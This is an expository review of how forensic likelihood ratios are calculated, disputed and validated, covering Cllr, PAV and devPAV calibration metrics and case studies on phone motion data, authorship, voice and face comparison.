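That would not settle disagreements about the model. Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods*, compare nine methods for a Y-chromosome DNA profile that matches the suspect but appears nowhere in the database. Fathers pass these profiles to their sons as a block, so a laboratory cannot multiply the frequencies of the parts. Suppose the database has 1,000 men, of whom 800 have a profile that no one else in it shares, and 50 profiles occur exactly twice. Four of the methods then give these LRs:

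| Method | Formula | LR |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian augmented count | (n + 3) / 2 | 502 |
| Augmented count | n + 1 | 1,001 |
| Brenner's kappa | (n + 1)² / (n − n₁) | 5,010 |
| Generalised Good | n × n₁ / (2n₂) | 8,000 |

n is the size of the database, n₁ is the number of profiles that occur once and n₂ is the number that occur twice. The last two methods use the many unique profiles as a sign that most profiles are rare. The first two do not use that information and differ only in how they estimate a frequency from a single observation. An interval for sampling variation within one method would not account for this sixteenfold difference between methods.

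### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raise a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They point out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs, so both the prior odds and the LR must be that person's own. Nothing in the theory justifies replacing the fact-finder's LR with the expert's. The two can differ even if nobody has made a mistake. One reason is that an LR against several alternatives depends on how probable each of them is, as with the tram and sitting at home, and the juror may weigh them differently from the expert. Another is that several models can fit the same data. The press release about the paper, published by Lab Manager as *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, gives the example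 of two experts who both reason correctly and report LRs of 50 and 500.

Lund and Iyer argue that experts should show the court how far the LR would move under other reasonable assumptions, rather than only list the assumptions they made. They want experts to state a test of plausibility, calculate the LR under as many models as possible that pass it, and show how the range of LRs widens as the assumptions are relaxed. They call the ordered sets of assumptions a lattice and the widening ranges an "uncertainty pyramid".

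Lund and Iyer tried this on simulated fingerprints, with 10,000 scores from matching pairs and 100,000 from non-matching pairs. The highest non-matching score was 36. At a score of 37, the range of plausible LRs had no upper limit, even with this much data. This is partly because the plausibility test accepts models in which a non-matching pair can never score 37. Few experts would believe such a model, and Lund and Iyer say that the criteria for plausibility are personal. The lower end of the range is more useful, since every model considered plausible gives an LR at least that high.

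In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) agree that fact-finders must use their own LRs, and call the objection a straw man because nobody recommends replacing those LRs with the expert's. In their account, the expert presents an LR and explains the hypotheses, data, methods and validation behind it. The other side cross-examines, and the court may ask the expert to consider further hypotheses. The fact-finder then accepts, rejects or modifies the expert's LR. Jurors cannot judge phone records without such help, so the expert's LR gives them a basis for forming their own view.

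They add that the objection, if valid, would apply to anything an expert tells a court, including the categorical conclusions that many examiners still give without stating any uncertainty. They regard sensitivity analysis as good practice, but say that changing the model fitted to one set of data often covers only a small part of the possible variation, and that choices about the hypotheses and the population can matter more. They also worry about the practical effect of the criticism, which someone raised in an Australian case 11 days after the paper appeared. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, also criticise Lund and Iyer's claim that decision theory gives no support for an expert giving an LR to a fact-finder.

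The straw-man charge is only partly fair, because descriptions of the framework often do put the expert's number directly into Bayes' rule. Vergeer, for example, says that the judge or jury supplies the prior knowledge and may update it with the expert's LR.

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Both accept that Bayes' rule applies to one person's probabilities and that an LR depends on the model and on the weights given to the alternatives. Whether an LR has a true value depends on what probability means, which calculation can't settle. In practice, they disagree about the expert's role, particularly whether the expert must work out a range of LRs for the court or can rely on cross-examination to expose the assumptions that matter.

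Gittelson and colleagues are right that the court needs the expert's assessment, but cross-examination is a poor way to find out how a classifier's LR would change under another model, because someone has to refit the system. The expert has the data and software to do this before the trial. For the Y-chromosome profile, an expert who reports an LR of 502 could add that other published methods give LRs between 1,001 and 8,000 with the same database, and explain why the report uses the lowest value.

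## Measuring the accuracy and calibration of a system

Limits keep an LR from being more extreme than the data support, but they don't show whether the LRs within them are right. To check that, a laboratory runs the finished system on validation cases for which it knows whether H1 or H2 is true, and scores the resulting LRs.

In a small test with six minutes of phone data, the three minutes of driving (H1) get LRs of 20, 5 and 0.5, and the three minutes of sitting (H2) get 0.05, 0.2 and 2. Four of the six LRs support the true hypothesis, so the accuracy is 67%.

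Squaring every LR gives the driving minutes LRs of 400, 25 and 0.25 and the sitting minutes LRs of 0.0025, 0.04 and 4. The accuracy is still 67%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which machine-learning researchers use to measure ranking, doesn't change either. It is the share of driving–sitting pairs in which the driving minute has the higher LR, which is 8 out of 9 before and after squaring. But someone who was sitting at home now faces an LR of 4 instead of 2. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) rejects both measures because neither shows whether the sizes of the LRs are right.

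### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) does depend on size:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log2(1 + 1/LR) over H1 cases + mean of log2(1 + LR) over H2 cases]

Each case has a penalty, which is small when the LR strongly supports the true hypothesis and grows without limit as the LR supports the wrong one more strongly. These are the penalties for the three driving minutes:

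| Original LR | Penalty | Penalty after squaring | Penalty after cubing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 3.17 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

The sitting minutes mirror the driving minutes and have the same penalties, so the means in the last row are also the values of Cllr. Squaring the LRs reduces the already small penalties for the two correct LRs but greatly increases the penalty for the misleading one. A system that always reports an LR of 1 has a penalty of log2(2) = 1 in every case. The cubed LRs have a Cllr above 1, so they are worse than no evidence at all, although they rank the six minutes exactly as well as the originals.

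The formula comes from Bayes' rule with prior odds of 1. An LR then gives H1 a posterior probability of LR / (1 + LR), and log2(1 + 1/LR) is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Cllr therefore penalises a system more when it gives the true hypothesis a lower probability. The two means have equal weight, so 5,000 H2 pairs count no more in total than 100 H1 pairs.

This kind of penalty also rewards honest LRs. Suppose a certain score occurs four times as often under H1 as under H2. With even prior odds, 80% of the cases with that score are H1 cases, and the expected penalty depends on the LR that the system reports for them:

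| Reported LR | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.34 |

The expected penalty is lowest only at the correct LR, 4, so the penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy has no such optimum, so a developer who tunes a system for accuracy has no reason to prefer an LR of 4 to an LR of 4 million.

Other strictly proper scoring rules weight errors differently. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) shows that each rule in a family of such rules gives different weights to low and high decision thresholds. Cllr uses the logarithmic rule and penalises the two kinds of misleading evidence equally, so an LR of 100 for an innocent person receives the same penalty as an LR of 1/100 for a guilty one. It is debatable whether this suits a criminal court, as *An overview of log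 likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges.

Cllr can also hide a rare but severe error because it is an average. An H2 case with an LR of a million has a penalty of about 20. That adds about 0.2 to Cllr if the test has 50 H2 cases, but only about 0.002 if it has 5,000.

### Separating discrimination from calibration

A high Cllr can mean that the system ranks cases badly or that its LRs have the wrong sizes. To separate the two, the laboratory applies the PAV algorithm to the validation LRs, using the known answers, and calculates Cllr again. PAV keeps the order of the LRs, apart from creating ties, and gives them the sizes that make Cllr as low as possible. The remaining penalty is the minimum Cllr, which measures discrimination. The difference between the two values is the calibration loss:

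calibration loss = Cllr − minimum Cllr

Ordered from lowest to highest LR, the six minutes are S S D S D D, where S is sitting and D is driving. Only the middle two are out of order, so PAV merges them. It gives the two lowest minutes an LR of 0, the middle two an LR of 1 and the two highest an LR of infinity. Four minutes now have no penalty and the other two have a penalty of 1 each, so the minimum Cllr is 0.33.

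| Version | Cllr | Minimum Cllr | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LRs | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Squared | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Cubed | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

By the figures in the first row, bad calibration accounts for nearly half the cost of the original LRs, but that share can't be taken literally, because PAV reached 0.33 by giving two driving minutes infinite LRs. No expert could defend an infinite LR with only three sitting minutes for comparison. Morrison describes PAV as a histogram whose bins adapt to the data, and with only six values, the bins can fit almost any chance pattern in the sample.

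Logistic regression is a less flexible recalibration method. Fitted to the same six values, it multiplies every log LR by about 0.94 and lowers Cllr by less than 0.001. The calibration loss of these LRs is therefore either 0.31 or almost zero, depending on how flexible the recalibration method is.

Machine-learning researchers often use another measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, compares each bin's average prediction with how often the event occurred, and averages the gaps. Noé and colleagues contrast it with Cllr, which measures both calibration and discrimination. Calibration alone isn't enough to choose between systems, because a system that always gives an LR of 1 has no calibration error.

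### Reading the plots

Laboratories also draw plots, usually with LRs on a logarithmic scale, because a single number can't show which LRs are wrong or in which direction.

A Tippett plot has one curve for H1 cases and one for H2 cases. Each curve shows the share of cases with an LR at or above the value on the horizontal axis. At an LR of 1 in the six-minute test, the H1 curve is at 2/3 and the H2 curve is at 1/3, so a third of the LRs under each hypothesis are misleading. A wide gap between the curves means good discrimination.

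The plot can also be used to check calibration quickly, because a calibrated system gives an LR of k or more in at most 1/k of H2 cases. The H2 curve should therefore be no higher than 10% at an LR of 10 and 1% at an LR of 100. In the cubed version of the test, the curve is at 33% at an LR of 8, where the limit is 12.5%. With only three sitting minutes, this excess could be due to chance, but the same percentage of 300 minutes could not.

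A PAV plot has the reported LR on the horizontal axis and the LR after PAV on the vertical axis. If the system is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If PAV gives 10 at a reported LR of 100, the line is below the diagonal there and the system overstates the evidence tenfold. The plot for the original six values shows why small samples need caution. It is flat at a PAV LR of 1 for reported LRs between 0.5 and 2, and all the other points are off the top or bottom of the page.

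The empirical cross-entropy (ECE) plot extends Cllr to other prior odds. With O for the prior odds, its height is

ECE = P(H1) × mean of log2(1 + 1/(LR × O)) over H1 cases + P(H2) × mean of log2(1 + LR × O) over H2 cases

The plot has one curve for the system's LRs, one for the same LRs after PAV, and a reference curve for a system that always reports an LR of 1. At prior odds of 1, the first curve equals Cllr and the second equals the minimum Cllr, and the gap between them is the calibration loss. Wherever the system's curve rises above the reference, a fact-finder with those prior odds would on average do better to ignore the evidence. At prior odds of 1 to 10, the reference is 0.44. The original six LRs score 0.29, the squared ones 0.33, and the cubed ones 0.45, just above the reference.

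Each fault has its own appearance in the three plots:

| Fault | Tippett plot | PAV plot | ECE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LRs too high | Both curves too far right | Line below the diagonal | System's curve worst on the left, at low prior odds |
| LRs too far from 1 | Long tails on the misleading side | Line flatter than the diagonal | System's curve may cross the reference at either end |
| LRs too close to 1 | Both curves bunched around 1 | Line steeper than the diagonal | Large gap above the PAV curve, but below the reference |
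| One huge misleading LR under H2 | Thin tail far to the right | Long flat step far below the diagonal | System's curve crosses the reference on the left only |

The last fault is easy to miss without an ECE plot. Suppose 1 of 350 H2 cases has an LR of a million. At even prior odds, this case adds about 0.03 to the penalty, which would go unnoticed against a reference of 1. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, it also adds about 0.03, but the reference is only 0.011, because someone who starts out almost certain of H2 is nearly always right without any evidence.

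A system with a Cllr below 1 improves decisions on average when the prior odds are even, but the prior odds for a suspect picked out of a large population are far lower. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* therefore overstates the benefit when it says that any such system will improve decisions.

### Competing measures of calibration

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure calibration. The oldest is to calculate a system's average LR over H2 cases and see how far it is from 1, the expected value for a calibrated system. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, explain why this works badly. In a calibrated system, the average of LR² over H2 cases equals the average LR over H1 cases, which can be enormous. If the natural log LRs are normally distributed with a standard deviation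 of 3, the LRs over H2 cases have a standard deviation of about 90. The average of 300 of them has a standard error of about 5, far too large for checking whether it is 1. Most samples give an average well below 1, but occasionally a single huge LR pushes it far above.

A second check is to count misleading LRs. A calibrated system gives LRs of 2 or more in at most half of H2 cases, but many badly calibrated systems also stay within that limit.

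*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps, 2021) introduced devPAV, the average vertical distance between the line on a PAV plot and the diagonal, measured in powers of ten. The average covers only the range between the lowest LR of any H1 case and the highest LR of any H2 case, because PAV gives zero or infinity outside it. For the six values, this range runs from 0.5 to 2 and the line is flat at an LR of 1, so devPAV is 0.15, or a factor of about 1.4. Squaring the LRs raises devPAV to 0.30, and cubing them raises it to 0.45.

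Only two of the six LRs, the 0.5 and the 2, affect that result. If the LR of 20 for the driving minute were 20 million instead, devPAV would stay at 0.15, and both Cllr and the calibration loss would improve slightly. None of these measures can detect an absurdly large LR that supports the true hypothesis, so a laboratory still needs separate limits on the size of LRs.

Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps compared the metrics on simulated log LRs with normal distributions. They varied the discrimination, with error rates from 24% down to 0.18%, and the number of H1 cases, from 50 to 300. They then miscalibrated the calibrated sets by making the LRs too large, too small, too extreme or too weak, and in a further experiment added one extreme misleading LR. A good metric had to separate miscalibrated sets from calibrated ones and give similar values to all calibrated sets. The average LR and the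 rate of misleading LRs often failed. Calibration loss did better, and devPAV did at least as well as calibration loss in almost all conditions. They recommended reporting both, with devPAV as the preferred metric.

Real log LRs are seldom normally distributed, so Klomp (2024) repeated the comparison on more realistic data in *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems*, a master's thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Klomp took the LRs of H2 cases from seven data sets on cartridge cases, gunshot residue and petrol, and generated matching H1 cases so that each set was calibrated by construction. An eighth set used normal distributions. Klomp then shifted or stretched the log LRs, recalculated each metric 1,000 times and measured how much its values for the calibrated and miscalibrated sets overlapped. Less overlap means the metric is better at detecting miscalibration.

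| Test cases (H1 / H2) | Overlap, calibration loss | Overlap, devPAV |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 150 | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| 150 / 450 | 3.1% | 13.0% |
| 300 / 900 | 0.3% | 4.4% |

On these data, calibration loss was the better detector at every size, which reverses the earlier ranking. But its normal value depends heavily on the amount of data. Klomp found that the values for calibrated sets of the three sizes overlapped by only 25% for calibration loss, compared with 92% for devPAV. A calibration loss of 0.05 could therefore be normal with 50 H1 cases but a sign of poor calibration with 300, whereas a given devPAV means roughly the same in both.

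Klomp also tried replacing the logarithmic penalty with others. With 150 H1 cases and normal curves, the overlap was 10% for the logarithmic penalty, 26% for the Brier score and 74% for simple misclassification, which can't detect LRs that are too extreme or too weak.

### Morrison's objection

Both leading metrics rely on PAV, which fits the same validation data that the laboratory uses to judge the system. Morrison's *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (2021) concludes that these metrics cannot measure calibration, at least for a system that someone has already calibrated properly.

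The calibration data and the validation data differ by chance, so a mapping that fits the first will never fit the second exactly. PAV then fits the validation data, including their chance variation. According to Morrison, the difference in Cllr reflects that variation and the flexibility of PAV, and does not indicate whether the system is well calibrated.

Morrison tested this on 10,000 samples, each with 50 H1 scores and 1,225 H2 scores. Likelihood ratios calculated from the true distributions would have had an average Cllr of 0.240. Cllr after PAV tended to be lower, which is possible only because PAV was fitted to the same labelled scores that were used to calculate Cllr. So the minimum Cllr is too low and the calibration loss too high.

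Morrison then repeated part of the devPAV study, using only perfectly calibrated distributions. A good metric should give about the same value for all of them. Across the distributions, median calibration loss varied 27-fold and median devPAV varied 5-fold. As discrimination improved, calibration loss fell and devPAV rose. Morrison concedes the comparison may be somewhat unfair, because one of the distributions had extremely good discrimination.

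*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) reports both the minimum Cllr and the calibration loss, but cautions that the minimum does not indicate the performance to expect on new data.

Morrison recommends instead that experts not use a calibration metric in casework, and that the court hear whether the expert used a suitable calibration model and whether the calibration data suited the case. In one case, the disputed recordings were of speakers with West Yorkshire accents, made with a covert microphone in a car with engine and traffic noise. The calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents, with one recording per person. Morrison argues that no metric would have helped, because an expert who chooses the wrong calibration data will use the same criteria to choose the wrong validation data, and the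 two sets will agree.

The last point is hard to dispute, and defenders of devPAV don't claim otherwise. The rest of the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. It shows that a calibration loss above zero doesn't prove a fault, but the metric can still be informative if the laboratory uses simulation to find what value to expect from a calibrated system with similar discrimination and the same number of test cases. Klomp's comparison works in much the same way, and with 300 H1 cases the calibrated and miscalibrated sets hardly overlapped.

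Klomp's tests favored the metrics, however, because even the mildest shift multiplied every LR by about 2.7, and the simulated LRs were independent of one another. Laboratories often have closer to 50 relevant sources than 300, and with about 50 the metrics missed many faults. Morrison's argument is therefore strongest when data are scarce, as they are in much casework.

In place of a metric, Morrison would rely on plots and on a Cllr above 1 to reveal gross errors. But a system can be badly miscalibrated long before its Cllr reaches 1. The squared LRs in the six-minute test badly overstate the evidence and still have a Cllr of 0.79, and a system with excellent discrimination could go much further wrong before reaching 1. Asking whether the model and data were well chosen also misses plain mistakes. An expert may choose both well but divide out prior odds of 9 to 1 twice, which makes every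 reported LR nine times too low. A PAV plot would show that error, and so would either metric with enough cases.

Morrison limits the objection to casework with calibrated systems, and allows these metrics in research and in choosing between systems. Researchers have continued to use them for those purposes. Vergeer's 2026 glass study reports a Cllr of 0.0225 in a typical run. Calibration loss made up about 30% of that Cllr, compared with about 70% of the Cllr for the best earlier model trained on comparable German data.

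### Testing calibration one range at a time

When a system reports an LR of a certain size, a court would ask how much that LR might overstate or understate the strength of the evidence. Hannig and Iyer try to answer this question for each range of LRs, with a margin for chance.

Their test applies the definition of calibration to a whole range of LRs, from a to b, which gives

share of H1 cases with an LR between a and b = mean over all H2 cases of (the LR if it is between a and b, otherwise 0)

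The calibration discrepancy is the log10 of the left side minus the log10 of the right side. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 sitting minutes, and 10 of them have LRs between 10 and 100, averaging 30. The right side is 10 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.30, so 30% of driving minutes should have LRs in that range. If only 15% do, the discrepancy is log10(0.15 / 0.30), or about −0.3, and LRs in that range are on average twice as high as they should be. A positive discrepancy would mean they are too low.

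To allow for chance, Hannig and Iyer use generalised fiducial inference. This method generates many pairs of H1 and H2 distributions that could plausibly have produced the test results, and calculates the discrepancy for each pair. The middle 95% of these values form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the LRs in that range are miscalibrated, and the interval gives a range for the size of the discrepancy. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the data can't show whether the LRs are miscalibrated. The method also gives a wider band that covers all the ranges at once, for judging the whole system rather than one reported LR.

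They applied the test to LRs from published methods:

| Evidence | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car paint | 36 cars | An LR of 12,000 is too high by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Glass | 200 objects | Too low below 10, too high between 10 and 1,000 |
| Ink | 40 inks | Close to calibrated |
| Fingerprints | Marks with varying amounts of detail | Too high between 1/100 and 10,000 |

After correction, a paint LR of 12,000 would be somewhere between 0.12 and 12, so the data don't establish which hypothesis the paint supports. The system multiplied separate LRs for seven chemical measurements, so double counting probably explains much of the excess.

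The AUC, which measures discrimination, did not reveal the problem. It was 0.982 for paint, 0.958 for glass and 0.94 for ink, but the paint system had by far the worst calibration and the ink system had the best. An ECE plot shows that the paint system is badly calibrated, as Hannig and Iyer acknowledge, but not how far an LR of 12,000 is from the right value. A PAV plot would give an estimate of that gap, but wouldn't show how much of it is due to chance.

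An earlier paper, *Are Reported Likelihood Ratios Well Calibrated?* (Vallone, Riman and Hannig, 2019), used the method to examine LRs that open-source software had calculated for a public collection of DNA profiles.

Hannig and Iyer checked the test on simulated cases. When the LRs came from the true distributions, the overall band included zero about 95% of the time, as it should. They then calculated LRs from normal curves that fitted the data imperfectly. With 100 H1 cases and 5,000 H2 cases, the test detected the fault about three times in four. With 100,000 of each, it detected the fault every time, although the LRs were wrong only by a factor of 2 or 3. When there are very many cases, a band that excludes zero may reveal an error too small to matter, so the size of the discrepancy is more useful than whether the band excludes zero.

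This answers part of Morrison's objection, because the intervals allow for chance differences in the validation data. It doesn't help with unsuitable data, and it can't check LRs beyond the range where H1 and H2 cases overlap, so it gives no result for the glass system above an LR of 1,000.

The intervals also assume that every comparison is independent, although the 780 comparisons of different inks came from only 40 inks, so they are probably too narrow. The ink system's interval just misses zero in a few ranges, but this may not be meaningful.

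## What published systems achieve

Published LR systems have Cllr values from almost 0 to well above 1, and the test data can affect the value as much as the method does. Van Lierop and colleagues found 136 publications from April 2006 to October 2022 on automated and partly automated LR systems. Of these, 80 gave a Cllr or a plot that showed it. Only 45 of the 80 also gave the minimum Cllr, which readers need to tell whether a poor result comes from discrimination or calibration.

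| Field | Publications reporting Cllr | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | 93% | 0.009 to 0.98 |
| Face comparison | 86% | 0.002 to 1.66 |
| Glass, paint and similar materials | 81% | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Fingermarks | 50% | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| DNA | 0% | None |

The reviewers suggest that DNA researchers may be following the habits of their field, and that Cllr would be practically 0 for clean samples anyway. The second reason doesn't apply to mixed or degraded samples.

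Cllr values vary widely even within a field. One publication on faces reported a Cllr of 0.12 on a European proficiency test from 2011 and 1.66 on the test from 2020. Results are easier to compare when researchers use the same data, as eight publications did with a set of voice recordings called forensic_eval_01. Their values run from 0.21 to 0.67. Two of the worst results have different causes. One system had a Cllr of 0.593 and a minimum of 0.198, so it ranked the recordings well but gave LRs of the wrong size, which better calibration could have corrected. The other had a Cllr of 0.674 and a minimum of 0.658, so better calibration could hardly have improved it.

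Van Lierop and colleagues conclude that the literature doesn't yet show what a "good" Cllr is, and they call for more public benchmarks. Their figures are biased somewhat towards good performance, because they took the best model for each data set.

A Cllr is easier to interpret alongside the LRs of an ideal system with the same value. The figures below assume a calibrated system whose log LRs follow the paired normal curves that Morrison uses for bi-Gaussianized calibration:

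| Cllr | Median LR when H1 is true | Misleading LRs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 3% |

Real systems depart from these curves, but the table shows how little a Cllr just below 1 is worth.

### From phone records to a likelihood ratio

The iPhone study by McCarthy and colleagues, from the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, covers every step from collecting data to reporting LRs. Fourteen people with an average age of 27 took part. Three missed sessions and three others filled in, so the data are complete for eleven people. Each participant carried four iPhones at once (a 6+, a 7, an 11 and an XR), in places such as a trouser pocket, a backpack or the hand. They walked, ran and cycled, used stairs, escalators and elevators, kicked and punched a punching bag, and travelled home by car, train and tram.

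The researchers then copied the phones' file systems and extracted two databases of movement records. They reduced 35 variables, such as steps and distance, to one record per minute. Many values were missing because an iPhone logs some things only when they happen. The researchers kept these gaps because a minute with no floors climbed is more likely in a car than on the stairs. They chose CatBoost as the classifier partly because it can use missing values directly.

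For each of the 171 pairs of activities, the researchers trained CatBoost on some of the participants and fitted a logistic regression to its scores. They divided the resulting odds by the ratio of the class counts to get likelihood ratios, which they limited with ELUB bounds. They weighted the two classes equally when training CatBoost, so dividing by the raw counts is correct only if they did not also weight the classes this way when fitting the logistic regression. They tested each system on people it had not been trained on.

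They call a system useful if its Cllr is below 1, and 167 of the 171 pairs met that standard. The average Cllr was 0.504, but the pairs varied widely:

| Cllr below | Pairs of activities |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 167 |
| 0.75 | 145 |
| 0.50 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 25 |

The four failures were train against tram, going up in an elevator against going down, punching against kicking, and punching against dragging. For train against tram, Cllr was 1.02 and the minimum Cllr was 0.94, so the records hardly differ and recalibration would not help. Some successes were marginal. Cllr was above 0.95 for dragging against cycling and for dragging against kicking, and it rose above 1 for both when the researchers tested the system on a type of phone missing from the training data.

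Violent movements were the hardest to recognise, although they are the ones police would most like to detect. The researchers used test records to assemble a 26-minute timeline in which someone sits, takes a tram, walks, attacks another person for two minutes and runs away. A system that compared groups of activities identified the right group in 24 of the 26 minutes, but missed the two minutes of the attack.

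### Two weaknesses in the phone study

McCarthy and colleagues fitted the calibration mapping to the classifier's scores on its own training data, which tends to push a defendant's likelihood ratios too far from 1, whether above or below it.

If the ELUB bounds come from the same scores, they will be too wide as well. In the earlier example with 100 driving and 300 sitting minutes, the upper bound was 160 because no sitting minute had a higher LR. If three sitting minutes from new people had LRs above 160, the bound would fall to about 50.

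The reported Cllr values already include any such damage, because the test participants were new to the system. The average of 0.504 is therefore a fair result for the system as built, and calibrating on fresh scores would probably improve it. The researchers plotted calibration only for the best and worst pairs, and both looked well calibrated. An expert who wanted to use any other pair in court would have to check its calibration first.

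The small number of participants is harder to fix. If one person in ten has an unusual way of moving, there is a 23% chance that none of 14 participants has it. The system could then treat such a person's ordinary walking as strong evidence of something else. The number of records does little to make up for this, because four phones carried by one person record the same event four times. To calculate their averages, the researchers resampled the phones and carrying positions 1,000 times but did not resample the people, so their results don't show how much Cllr might change with another 14 participants.

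They did test the effects of a new location and a new type of phone. Cllr did not increase when the phone was carried somewhere new, which is useful because police often can't find out where a phone was. With a new type of phone, Cllr rose by 0.04 on average, and for distinguishing travel by car from going up in an elevator, it rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The newest of the four phone models came out in 2019, so the increase could be larger with a current phone.

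### Authorship

Ghatpande and colleagues had far more people but little text from each. They used two blog posts by each of 2,287 Japanese authors, cut to about 1,000 characters. Their best fused system had a Cllr of 0.325, including a calibration loss of only 0.033. Among pairs whose LR supported the true hypothesis, the geometric mean LR was about 77 for posts by the same author and about 1/45 for posts by different authors. No pair by different authors had an LR above about 65.

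The system's implausible LR of 10²⁸ came from two posts whose author scattered commas through the text and spelled words in unusual ways. The evidence was clearly strong, but the data cannot justify a number that large. The researchers suggest shrinkage as a remedy. They also expect the system to perform worse when it compares different kinds of text, such as an email and a social media post, as is common in casework.

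*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* shows how much the kind of text matters. It applies one classifier to 15 collections of English writing and converts the scores either with logistic regression or with the correction for repetitive texts. These are some of the results:

| Texts | Cllr, logistic regression | Cllr, correction for repetition |
|---|---|---|
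| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.313 |
| Blog posts | 0.412 | 0.409 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 | 0.479 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.777 |

The choice of conversion changed Cllr by at most 0.11, while the kind of text changed it by more than 0.6. An expert therefore can't defend an LR for a formal letter by citing the result from chat logs.

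The researchers also varied the length of the texts from 100 to 9,500 tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. Every method gave a Cllr above 0.9 when there were only about 100 tokens of text messages known to be by the suspect. With 9,500 tokens each of known and disputed emails from a technology company, the correction for repetition reached a Cllr of 0.05.

Logistic regression did even better on some of these emails, with a Cllr below 0.005, but for other combinations of lengths its Cllr was above 1. The researchers attribute the failures to a calibration set of only 40 comparisons, half of them between texts by the same author. The small calibration set may also explain the near-perfect results. If the two groups of 20 scores don't overlap, logistic regression can fit an almost arbitrarily steep line, and the LRs become enormous. Cllr is then close to 0 as long as every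 test case falls on the correct side. But in a test with 20 cases of each kind, a single misleading LR of 10¹² adds 1 to Cllr. A laboratory that tested only one of the successful combinations would not see this problem.

### Voices

Many current voice systems use the two-level model to compare neural-network embeddings, then calibrate the result with logistic regression. Vergeer cites a study of such embeddings that reported a Cllr of 0.189 for male speakers in matched conditions. Transforming the embeddings to make their distribution closer to normal reduced Cllr to 0.163. These LRs came directly from the two-level model, so calibrating them afterwards might reduce Cllr further.

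Recordings in real cases are often short, which weakens the evidence. A commentary on studies of firearms examiners illustrates this with the voice system that Weber, Enzinger and colleagues tested in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (2022). The shorter the disputed recording was, the closer the LRs tended to be to 1. A well-calibrated system should behave this way, but calibrating it requires data as short as the recording in the case. If the expert calibrates on long recordings and applies the mapping to a short one, the LR can be badly wrong. In *Validation of an embedding-based forensic voice comparison system using short speech samples*, Wang, Zhang and Chan (2026) therefore varied both the length of speech and the size of the calibration set, using forensically realistic recordings of 90 Cantonese and 90 Mandarin speakers.

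A system with a good average can also work badly for some speakers. *CoLMbo-SV (2026)* describes a study of a forensic voice system that performed well overall but had a much worse Cllr for a minority of speakers. For example, suppose Cllr is 0.1 for nine speakers in ten and 1.0 for the tenth, for whom the system is worthless. The average is 0.19, about the same as the result that Vergeer quotes. The expert usually has too few recordings of a suspect to tell which group the suspect is in.

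### Faces

*Automated face recognition in forensic science* (Jacquet and Champod, 2020) reported that face comparison had no standardised and validated method for presenting the output of automatic systems in court. Specialists compared the images by eye when a case might go to trial. Image quality was one difficulty, as only 3.2% of images in Swiss police data from 2013 were suitable for automatic systems.

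Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial system used in forensic practice and seven open-source ones. Very few databases contain CCTV images of many known people from each ancestry group, so Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 groups. Geradts used an image-editing model to place them in everyday scenes, then degraded the images to resemble CCTV, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide. The systems compared these images with a passport-style photo. Geradts calibrated the scores with logistic regression and ELUB, and tested the LRs on people not used for calibration.

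| System | Cllr, good-quality scenes | Cllr, CCTV stills | Cllr, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Most accurate open-source system on stills | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.362 |
| Least accurate open-source system | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.500 |

These values may be optimistic, because the artificial people did not age or change expression as real people do. The software must also detect a face before comparing it, and at its default setting the commercial system failed to detect one in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces from CCTV and video. Excluding those images from a test would have overstated the system's performance.

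The overall values also don't show differences between groups. The systems tend to give higher scores to pairs of different people from some groups, so a high score in those groups is weaker evidence that two images show the same person. Geradts calibrated the scores once for everyone and once for each group, then compared the resulting LRs for images of the same person. Relative to the average group, the shared calibration made LRs too high by a factor of about 2 for Indonesian faces and too low by a factor of about 2.6 for northern European faces.

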